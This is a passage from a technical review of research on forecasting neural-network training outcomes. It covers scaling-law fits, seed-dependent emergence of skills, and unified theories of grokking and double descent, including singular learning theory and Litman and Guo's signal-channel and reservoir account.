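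The conclusion is plausible, but the method exaggerates the jumps. If researchers select questions because the model gets them right from a certain checkpoint onwards, accuracy on those questions will rise sharply at that checkpoint. Grouping questions this way also requires results from later checkpoints, so nobody could do it during a run.

Li and colleagues also propose two measures that a developer could use during training. Both track how text moves through OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer sends a token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. One measure compares the sequences of experts that different texts pass through, and the other compares the experts that a single text uses in neighbouring layers. After the loss levelled off, different texts shared more of their paths, and the paths became more consistent from layer to layer.

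Li and colleagues report that both measures correlate strongly with benchmark results. The measures use only training texts and take little compute. Unlike the progress measures for modular addition, they don't require knowing the finished circuit. But any two quantities that change steadily over ten checkpoints will correlate strongly. The measures also track a model's current ability, and a forecast would need them to change before that ability does. They apply only to mixture-of-experts models.

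### Extrapolating the loss

Developers of large language models more often forecast from smaller runs, using scaling laws. For a family of similar networks with N parameters and D training tokens, a common formula for the final test loss is

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fitted it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, using more than 400 models with up to about 16 billion parameters. They obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

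For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54, or 2.58. For one with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, about the size of the later Chinchilla model, it predicts 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or 1.94. The second run takes roughly 4,900 times as much computation as the first.

The constants are less certain than they look, and fits that give similar predictions near the data can differ further from it. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data from a published chart, refitted the formula and got E = 1.82 and b = 0.37. Their fit predicts a loss of 1.97 for the large model, close to the original forecast, but implies that unlimited data would lower that loss by only a further 0.08, half as much as the original fit implies.

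### Why the exponents are fitted

Researchers fit the exponents because they do not agree on what determines them. The candidates Simon and colleagues list include the number of dimensions along which the data vary, how networks pack many features into few units, and power laws in the structure of the task. The architecture and the optimizer may also matter.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have since derived the exponent for data in one setting. They start from the fact that the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). In a sample of D tokens, chance produces spurious correlations of about D^(−1/2), so a model can detect real ones only up to a distance of about

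n* = D^(1/(2β)).

The other ingredient is how much context helps. With n preceding tokens to go on, the uncertainty about the next token exceeds its lowest possible value by about n^(−γ). If a model quickly learns to use all the context within n*, substituting n* for n gives

loss above the minimum ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)).

On TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, so ten times as much data lengthens the usable context 3.7-fold and cuts the excess loss to 65% of its previous value. The exponent relating excess loss to the amount of data is 0.185, compared with 0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. Both exponents agreed well with the learning curves of small transformers, without being fitted to them.

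Small errors in an exponent cause large errors in a long extrapolation. By this formula, halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much data on the stories and 137 times as much on the Wikipedia articles. Given the stated uncertainty in the Wikipedia exponent, the latter figure could be from about 65 to 390.

Cagnetta and colleagues estimate γ from the losses of a trained model, because counting long contexts directly would take far too much text. The theory gives the scaling law's exponent but not its multiplicative constant. They expect the theory to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which do not learn quickly enough within the usable context. Their experiments covered dependencies across a few tens of tokens, and they leave open whether the result holds for models with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

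### From the loss to a particular skill

An accurate forecast of the loss may still poorly predict when a particular skill will appear. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found that exam scores stayed flat until the loss fell below a threshold. Suppose a skill is expected to appear in a 70-billion-parameter model when the loss reaches 1.97. By the 2022 constants, that takes about 720 billion tokens. If the true threshold is 1.95, it takes 1.06 trillion. A threshold only 1% lower requires almost 50% more tokens because the loss is falling so slowly by then.

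Nobody knows the threshold for a new skill until some model has crossed it. One way to address this is to fine-tune small models on the task. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding that this can make the skill appear in smaller models.

Some forecasts of benchmark scores have been accurate. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues used small models to predict the loss on each task and then converted that loss into accuracy. For models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the forecasts were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks. The small models took about 1% of the computation used for the larger ones. Forecasts were worse for tasks whose scores fluctuated more between checkpoints.

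Lourie, Hu and Cho's broader survey of existing results, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. Extrapolation can therefore be accurate on a task with a known smooth trend, but that trend is weak evidence about other tasks.

### When only the random seed differs

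Most scaling studies train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds that differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds per network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of runs that had learned to add longer numbers and one of runs that had not.

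As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Successful runs first appeared in three-layer networks, which were smaller than the networks in which most runs succeeded. Results still formed two clusters, successes and failures, when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss, so the choice of metric does not explain the clusters.

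That test used longer numbers than the training data, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that performance on the training distribution may vary much less. Their experiment with the MMLU exam avoids this objection because both the training and test data included questions from the exam. They randomized the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and trained 80 such copies on a mixture of 10% exam questions and 90% news text.

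On the multiple-choice exam, some copies scored close to zero and others scored at or above 25%, the rate for guessing. The low-scoring copies had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the split reflects format more than knowledge of the subjects. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the copies scored at about the guessing rate or above. The distribution of general language-modelling loss across seeds had a single smooth peak, so the loss did not indicate that exam scores would split into two groups.

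A forecast of when a skill will appear may therefore have to be a probability. Suppose the chance that a model learns the skill rises steadily with size, from 20% for a small model to 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. A developer who trains one of each has a 32% chance of seeing the skill first appear in the medium model and stay, the same chance of seeing it only in the large one, and a 20% chance of seeing it appear at one size and vanish at a larger one.

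Estimating such a probability takes many runs. If half of all runs succeed, the standard error is about 6 percentage points with 80 runs and 22 points with five. Zhao and colleagues note that repeating large runs this often would cost too much, so they retrained only part of a finished model.

Knowing the starting weights might not remove the uncertainty about how a training run will turn out. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes a 2021 finding that changing a single initial weight by about one part in ten billion can affect training as much as redrawing all of them. Where training is that sensitive, running a seed may be the only way to learn its outcome, and a predictor that uses less compute could at best estimate the probability of each outcome.

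Early oscillations in the training loss may help predict whether a small network will generalize, and measuring them requires only the first few hundred losses. Class separation, measured on labelled held-out examples, can indicate that generalization has begun, but it does not predict how long the improvement will take or how steep it will be. Scaling laws work best for average loss. When fitted to a series of smaller runs with the same kind of network and data, they predict both the loss and the amount of data needed to reach it. Predicting a single skill also requires a measured link between loss and performance, and runs with different seeds to show how often the skill appears. For a new task, a developer has to set the thresholds and fit the constants again, using runs that have already succeeded or failed at that task.

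## Theories that claim to cover every case

If a theory derived grokking, double descent and ordinary training from one mechanism, developers might not have to fit new constants for every task. Researchers have proposed several such theories since 2022, which differ in how much information about a training run they require before they can describe it.

### Patterns learned at different speeds

In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2022) hypothesize that the two effects are instances of the same learning process. A network could fit its training set using many different patterns, which vary in how fast the network learns them and how well they carry over to new data.

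Suppose that by step 100 a network can learn a rough rule that gets 60% of new examples right, by step 1,000 it can memorize individual training examples, and by step 100,000 it can learn an exact rule. If memorization interferes with the rough rule, test accuracy rises to 60%, falls, and later climbs towards 100%, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. If the task has no useful rough rule, test accuracy stays at chance until the network learns the exact rule, which is known as grokking.

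Davies and his co-authors apply the same idea to model size, since a larger network may learn a pattern that a smaller one cannot learn in the same number of steps. They report what they call model-wise grokking, in which good test performance appears only at sizes well beyond those that can fit the training data. This effect supports the parallel between model size and training time. But Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that the size at which a skill appears can vary with the random seed, so a single run at each size may make the change look sharper than it is.

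The deep linear network of Saxe and colleagues provides a test of the idea because it learns each pattern at a known speed. The earlier example had a real component of strength 1 and a spurious one of strength 0.2. Adding a second real component of strength 0.05 should produce a second descent, since the network learns it last. By the formula, test error falls from 1 to about 0.0025, rises to 0.041 as the network learns the spurious component, and then falls only to 0.040.

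The second descent is tiny because a component's strength determines both how fast this network learns it and how much it matters. For a large second descent, or for grokking, the network must be slow to learn an important component. The hypothesis allows for this but takes the learning speeds as given. Someone planning a run would need to calculate them from the data and the network, and also know which patterns generalize.

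### Circuit competition at different model sizes

Varma and colleagues' theory of circuit efficiency explains how the outcome of training a given network depends on the amount of data. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) extends this account of competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits to networks of different sizes. It distinguishes four kinds of training dynamics, depending on model size and the amount of data.

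The extension adds a second quantity, the number of examples a network can memorize. Suppose there are 3,000 training examples and three networks with the following made-up properties. The critical size is the number of examples above which the generalizing circuit is more efficient.

| Network | Examples it can memorize | Critical dataset size | Result with 3,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 | 4,000 | Cannot memorize everything, so it fits more data only by learning part of the rule |
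| Medium | 3,000 | 3,500 | Memorizes everything and does not generalize |
| Large | 10,000 | 2,000 | Memorizes first and generalizes later |

Test error is moderate for the small network, high for the medium one and low for the large one, so it follows a double descent curve as network size increases. With 5,000 examples, the medium network could no longer memorize them all and would be above its critical size, so its peak in test error should shrink or disappear. Huang and colleagues make two predictions about when double descent occurs and report experiments that support both.

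They also extended the account to networks that learn several tasks at once, to show how an arithmetic task can become an emergent ability. For example, memorization could use up a small network's capacity, so that only a larger network learns the arithmetic rule. *Reason to Rote* found heavy overlap between memorizing and generalizing components, which makes it doubtful that language models work this way.

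Given a network's memorizing capacity and the critical dataset size, the theory predicts whether the network will generalize, but it has no formula for how many training steps that will take. A developer could estimate the capacity by training the network on random labels, but finding the critical dataset size still requires training on the real task. Varma and colleagues also found that the critical size depends on what the network learned earlier, so one value per network may not be enough.

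### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe models in which many settings of the parameters produce the same predictions. The theory concerns a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible settings instead of choosing one. Its initial distribution of belief is called the prior. After seeing n examples, the learner multiplies its belief in each setting by e^(−n × average loss) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

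Consider a region of parameter space around one solution, whose average loss is L. Settings whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n end up with almost no belief. The total belief in the region is therefore roughly e^(−nL) times the share of the prior that lies within 1/n of the lowest loss. If that share shrinks as n^(−c), then taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives

nL + c ln n.

The learner assigns the most probability to the region where this sum is lowest. The number c is the learning coefficient. For a single parameter w whose loss rises as w², the values of w with a loss within 1/n of the minimum form an interval whose width is proportional to n^(−1/2), so c is 1/2. If the loss rises as w⁴, the interval is wider, with a width proportional to n^(−1/4), so c is 1/4.

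In a conventional statistical model, each of the d parameters adds 1/2 to c, so c = d/2 and the second term penalizes the parameter count. Neural networks usually have a smaller c. In the two-weight network that multiplies its input by a and then b, every point on the curve ab = 1 is a solution. Only movement away from the curve raises the loss, so c is 1/2 even though the network has two parameters.

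The formula predicts that a learner can switch abruptly from one solution to another as data accumulate. Suppose the simpler of two solutions has a loss 0.01 higher and a learning coefficient 20 lower than the other. The learner uses the simpler solution as long as 0.01n is less than 20 ln n, which holds until n, the number of training examples, is about 19,800.

| Examples | Cost of higher loss, 0.01n | Saving from lower c, 20 ln n | Odds |
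|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | Overwhelmingly for the simpler solution |
| 19,000 | 190 | 197 | About 1,100 to 1 for the simpler solution |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | About even |
| 20,500 | 205 | 199 | About 620 to 1 for the more complex solution |

Increasing the data by 8%, from 19,000 examples to 20,500, reverses the preference almost completely. The switch point depends heavily on the inputs. If the difference in loss were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the switch would come at about 9,100 examples.

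Unlike grokking, which happens during training on a fixed dataset, this switch happens as the number of examples grows. It also goes from a simpler solution to a more complex one, while grokking usually goes the other way. Once a network has memorized its data, its training loss is close to zero, so L is nearly the same for the memorizing and generalizing solutions. If the generalizing solution has the lower c, the formula favours it at every dataset size. That is a reason to expect generalization eventually, but the formula doesn't include training steps, so it can't be used to calculate the delay.

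Zhang, Shen and colleagues applied the theory to modular arithmetic in March 2026, measuring how well a short program could describe the weights of a 48-layer transformer. They sorted each layer's weights into four equal groups by size, replaced every weight with its group number, and cut the result into four-by-four blocks. A block counts as simple if small random programs often produce it, and repeated blocks add little to the total score. Because the weights are grouped by rank, shrinking them uniformly, as weight decay does, would not change the score.

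The score stayed high while the network was memorizing, dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as generalization emerged, and was lowest at step 100,000. This is good evidence that the network became simpler, but the score is not the learning coefficient. To connect the two, Zhang, Shen and colleagues designed a separate model whose learning coefficient they could calculate, and they report that it also groks. The score is also of limited use for forecasting, because it dropped sharply in the same interval in which accuracy improved.

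### Whether gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner

An important objection to singular learning theory is that it assumes Bayesian learning, which nobody uses to train large networks. A Bayesian learner compares all settings of the parameters at once, whereas gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and may never come near the region that the formula favours. Training from Liu and colleagues' prepared starting weights is an extreme case, because it ended at a nearby solution that generalized badly.

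One reply is that gradient descent becomes a Bayesian method if each step adds the right amount of random noise and training continues long enough. Rubin and colleagues used this kind of training to derive their threshold for feature learning. Ordinary training adds a different kind of noise, through its choice of minibatches, and usually stops much sooner.

A second reply is that ordinary training may reach similar solutions anyway. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Mingard and colleagues found that the functions stochastic gradient descent finds most often are largely the ones a Bayesian learner considers most probable. The experiments with random search are relevant because drawing weights at random and keeping the networks that fit is a form of Bayesian sampling. Peleg and Hein found that gradient descent did much better than random search on 16 images, while Pakman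 and colleagues found that its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. Bayesian sampling may therefore approximate gradient descent better with more data, at least in small networks.

Chen and colleagues gave a third reply in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). They studied a network small enough to analyse by hand and found that the solutions a Bayesian learner switches between also shape training by gradient descent. Both kinds of learning moved from simple, high-loss solutions to complex, low-loss ones. This supports using the theory to identify possible stages of training, but not to predict how long each stage lasts, because that depends on how gradient descent gets from one solution to the next.

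Applying the theory requires the loss and the learning coefficient of every solution that a Bayesian learner might prefer. Theorists can calculate both for a few simple models, but for ordinary networks researchers estimate the learning coefficient by sampling parameter settings around weights that training has already found. From these values, the formula predicts which solution the learner will prefer and how abruptly that preference will change with more data. The formula does not predict whether the preferred solution will generalize, because a simple solution can be wrong.

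### Signal channel and reservoir

Litman and Guo (2026) make the broadest claim. In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, they argue that one decomposition of the test error accounts for benign overfitting (harmless fitting of noise), double descent, implicit regularization and grokking in networks of any finite size, even when the features change during training.

They treat the errors on all the training examples as a single list of numbers. A direction in this space is a pattern of errors, such as "too high on the first example and too low on the second". The neural tangent kernel determines how quickly training reduces the error in each direction. Because the kernel changes as features change, Litman and Guo add up its effects over the whole run:

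W = ∫ P(t)ᵀ K(t) P(t) dt.

Here K(t) is the kernel for the training examples at time t, and P(t) converts the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs at the start of training into the gradient at time t. Under squared loss, this gradient is proportional to the errors. The matrix W measures how much loss training would remove in each direction. Litman and Guo call the directions where training removes some loss the signal channel, and those where it removes none the reservoir.

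A model with one weight shows the difference between the signal channel and the reservoir. It predicts wx and trains on two copies of the input 1, one labelled 1.2 and the other 0.8. Both predictions always equal w, so training can move them together but cannot separate them. Training settles at w = 1, the average of the labels. That average lies in the signal channel, and each label's deviation of 0.2 from it lies in the reservoir.

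The disagreement does not affect predictions for new inputs, and Litman and Guo prove that this is true of reservoirs in general. Test predictions change only when the weights change, and an error in the reservoir never changes the weights. If it did, training would have removed some loss in that direction. The proof holds for any set of test inputs.

The table lists their four sources of test error and, in brackets, the familiar effects they assign to each. They attribute double descent to noise that moves between the two columns as the model grows.

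| | In the signal channel | In the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| True pattern | The network learns it, beginning with the fastest directions (implicit regularization) | The network misses it until the kernel changes (grokking) |
| Label noise | The network learns it and test error rises | Test predictions do not change (benign overfitting) |

Litman and Guo argue that minibatch training limits the damage from noise in the signal channel. A real pattern pushes the weights the same way at every step, so its effect, which they call drift, grows in proportion to the number of steps. Random differences between minibatches partly cancel, so their effect, called diffusion, grows only as the square root of the number of steps. Over 10,000 steps of one unit each, a steady push moves a prediction by 10,000 units, while random pushes move it by about 100.

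However, wrong labels can also push the weights steadily, because training reuses the same wrong labels in every epoch. The bound on noise therefore includes a drift term, which is about √n times smaller than the drift from a real pattern, where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, it is about 0.45% as large, ignoring constants, and longer training does not reduce this proportion. The bound also assumes that replacing two training examples hardly changes the gradients in the noise directions, which may not hold for a network that is memorizing individual examples.

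### The test of train-test coupling

Litman and Guo's most striking theorem concerns what they call train-test coupling. Under squared loss and with very small steps, there is a matrix A for which

change in test outputs = A × change in training outputs,

over any part of the run and however much the kernel changes. In the experiment they report, the change in the kernel reached 4.8 times its original size and ended at 2.4 times, so training was far from lazy. The changes in test outputs calculated from A had a correlation of 0.991 with the real ones and a relative error of 0.165.

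The correlation is high, but the error is still about a sixth of the total change. Litman and Guo describe the relation as exact, so the discrepancy presumably comes from finite steps or numerical approximation. More importantly for forecasting, calculating A requires the kernel between the test and training inputs at every moment of the run, so the test checks an account of a run that has already happened. An appendix shows how to apply these matrices without storing them, by solving equations forwards and backwards along the observed run, but this still requires training the network first.

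Another appendix proves that the training record alone cannot determine the test result. Litman and Guo take any network and add a term that depends on the weights and is zero at every training example but non-zero at one test input. The two networks train identically, with the same losses and the same kernel on the training data, but their test outputs change by different amounts.

Litman and Guo exclude such cases by assuming that the network is smooth, and they derive a bound that tightens as the training examples become denser. They acknowledge that this bound works best for data with few dimensions. If the data vary in ten dimensions and the network has six well-behaved derivatives, ten times as many examples tighten the bound by only about 21%.

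### What the reservoir can hold

Litman also presented the theory in an essay, *A Theory of Deep Learning*, which he posted to the forum Hacker News under the name elonlit. The comments there are informal, but one reader asked the right question, which is why training should put signal and noise in the right places. That reader called the argument "close to circular" if the reservoir is simply whatever does not transfer to test data. Another thought the theory redescribes what networks do without explaining why.

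The definition is not circular, because it mentions only training data, and Litman and Guo then prove that the reservoir does not affect test outputs. The charge of circularity is stronger against the claim that noise ends up in the reservoir, which the theorem does not establish. In their own experiment with 20% label noise, the signal channel contained wrong labels as well as real structure. To separate the two, they introduce a measure of complexity and rank directions by the loss removed per unit of complexity. Their theorem holds for any such measure, so the user has to choose one that suits the data, and researchers have not agreed on a measure of simplicity.

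The explanation of benign overfitting has a more serious problem. Under squared loss, training does not change error in the reservoir. A network that ends with zero training error therefore had no error there at the start, and any label noise it fitted must have been in the signal channel. If the kernel has full rank, meaning that training can move the outputs in every direction, the reservoir is empty. Overparametrized networks with distinct training inputs usually have full-rank kernels.

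Litman and Guo partly address this with a bound for directions where training removes very little loss. The effect of such a direction on test outputs is at most proportional to the square root of the loss removed, so removing a ten-thousandth as much loss makes the bound a hundredth as large. But in their formulas for linear models, these are directions the network has hardly fitted. The entry in W is 2% of its maximum when training has fitted 1% of the error in a direction, and 99.99% when it has fitted 99%. The bound can therefore explain why stopping early keeps some noise out of the predictions, but not why a network can fit noise completely and still do well on test data.

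Their appendix on networks with a fixed kernel gives a better explanation. Fitting noise raises the test error by an amount proportional to the noise variance times a sum over directions. Each term compares how much a direction changes the test outputs with how much it changes the training outputs. Fitting noise is harmless when the sum is small. This explanation agrees with earlier kernel theory and does not require a reservoir.

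The detailed derivations of double descent, implicit regularization and grokking also assume a fixed kernel. This severely limits the account of grokking, because under squared loss a network with a fixed kernel stops changing once it fits its training data exactly. Test accuracy can then rise long after training accuracy reaches 100% only if small training errors remain. Litman and Guo say the kernel can change and bring a true pattern into the signal channel, but they give no formula for how long that takes.

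### A training rule derived from the theory

The Hacker News reader who called the theory a redescription also asked where the "knob" was for practitioners to turn. Litman and Guo do provide one. Their rule updates a parameter only when the examples in a minibatch agree well enough about which way it should move. For a minibatch of b examples, the condition is

(average gradient)² > variance of the gradients / (b − 1).

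Suppose five examples give one parameter gradients of 3, 1, 2, 2 and 2. The square of their average is 4, which is above the threshold of 0.1, so the rule updates the parameter. If the gradients are 5, −3, 4, −4 and 3, the square of their average is 1, which is below the threshold of 3.5, so the rule does not update it. In practice, Litman and Guo add a gradual version of the rule, which uses running averages, to a standard optimizer.

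On division modulo 97, with a quarter of the table used for training, the rule reached 95% held-out accuracy at step 5,950, compared with step 29,450 for AdamW. It also helped in fine-tuning a small language model on human preferences after the preferred and rejected answers were swapped in 30% of the pairs. Final accuracy on clean preferences, over three runs, rose from 56.6% to 64.1%.

These results suggest that agreement between examples is a useful sign of a pattern that will generalize. They are weaker evidence for the wider theory, because the rule follows from a calculation about a single step and does not depend on the reservoir. The rule's guarantee also assumes that each minibatch is new to the network. A grokking run goes through the same examples many times, so the guarantee does not cover the fivefold speed-up, which is an experimental finding.

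The rule changes when a network generalizes, but it doesn't predict the step at which this happens. Litman and Guo's theory can make predictions before training only through its fixed-kernel formulas. If the user knows the kernel, the true pattern and the noise, these formulas predict whether, when and how gradually test error will fall. When features change, the theory needs the kernel at every moment of the run, which is known only after the run, and by then the user could have measured the test error directly.
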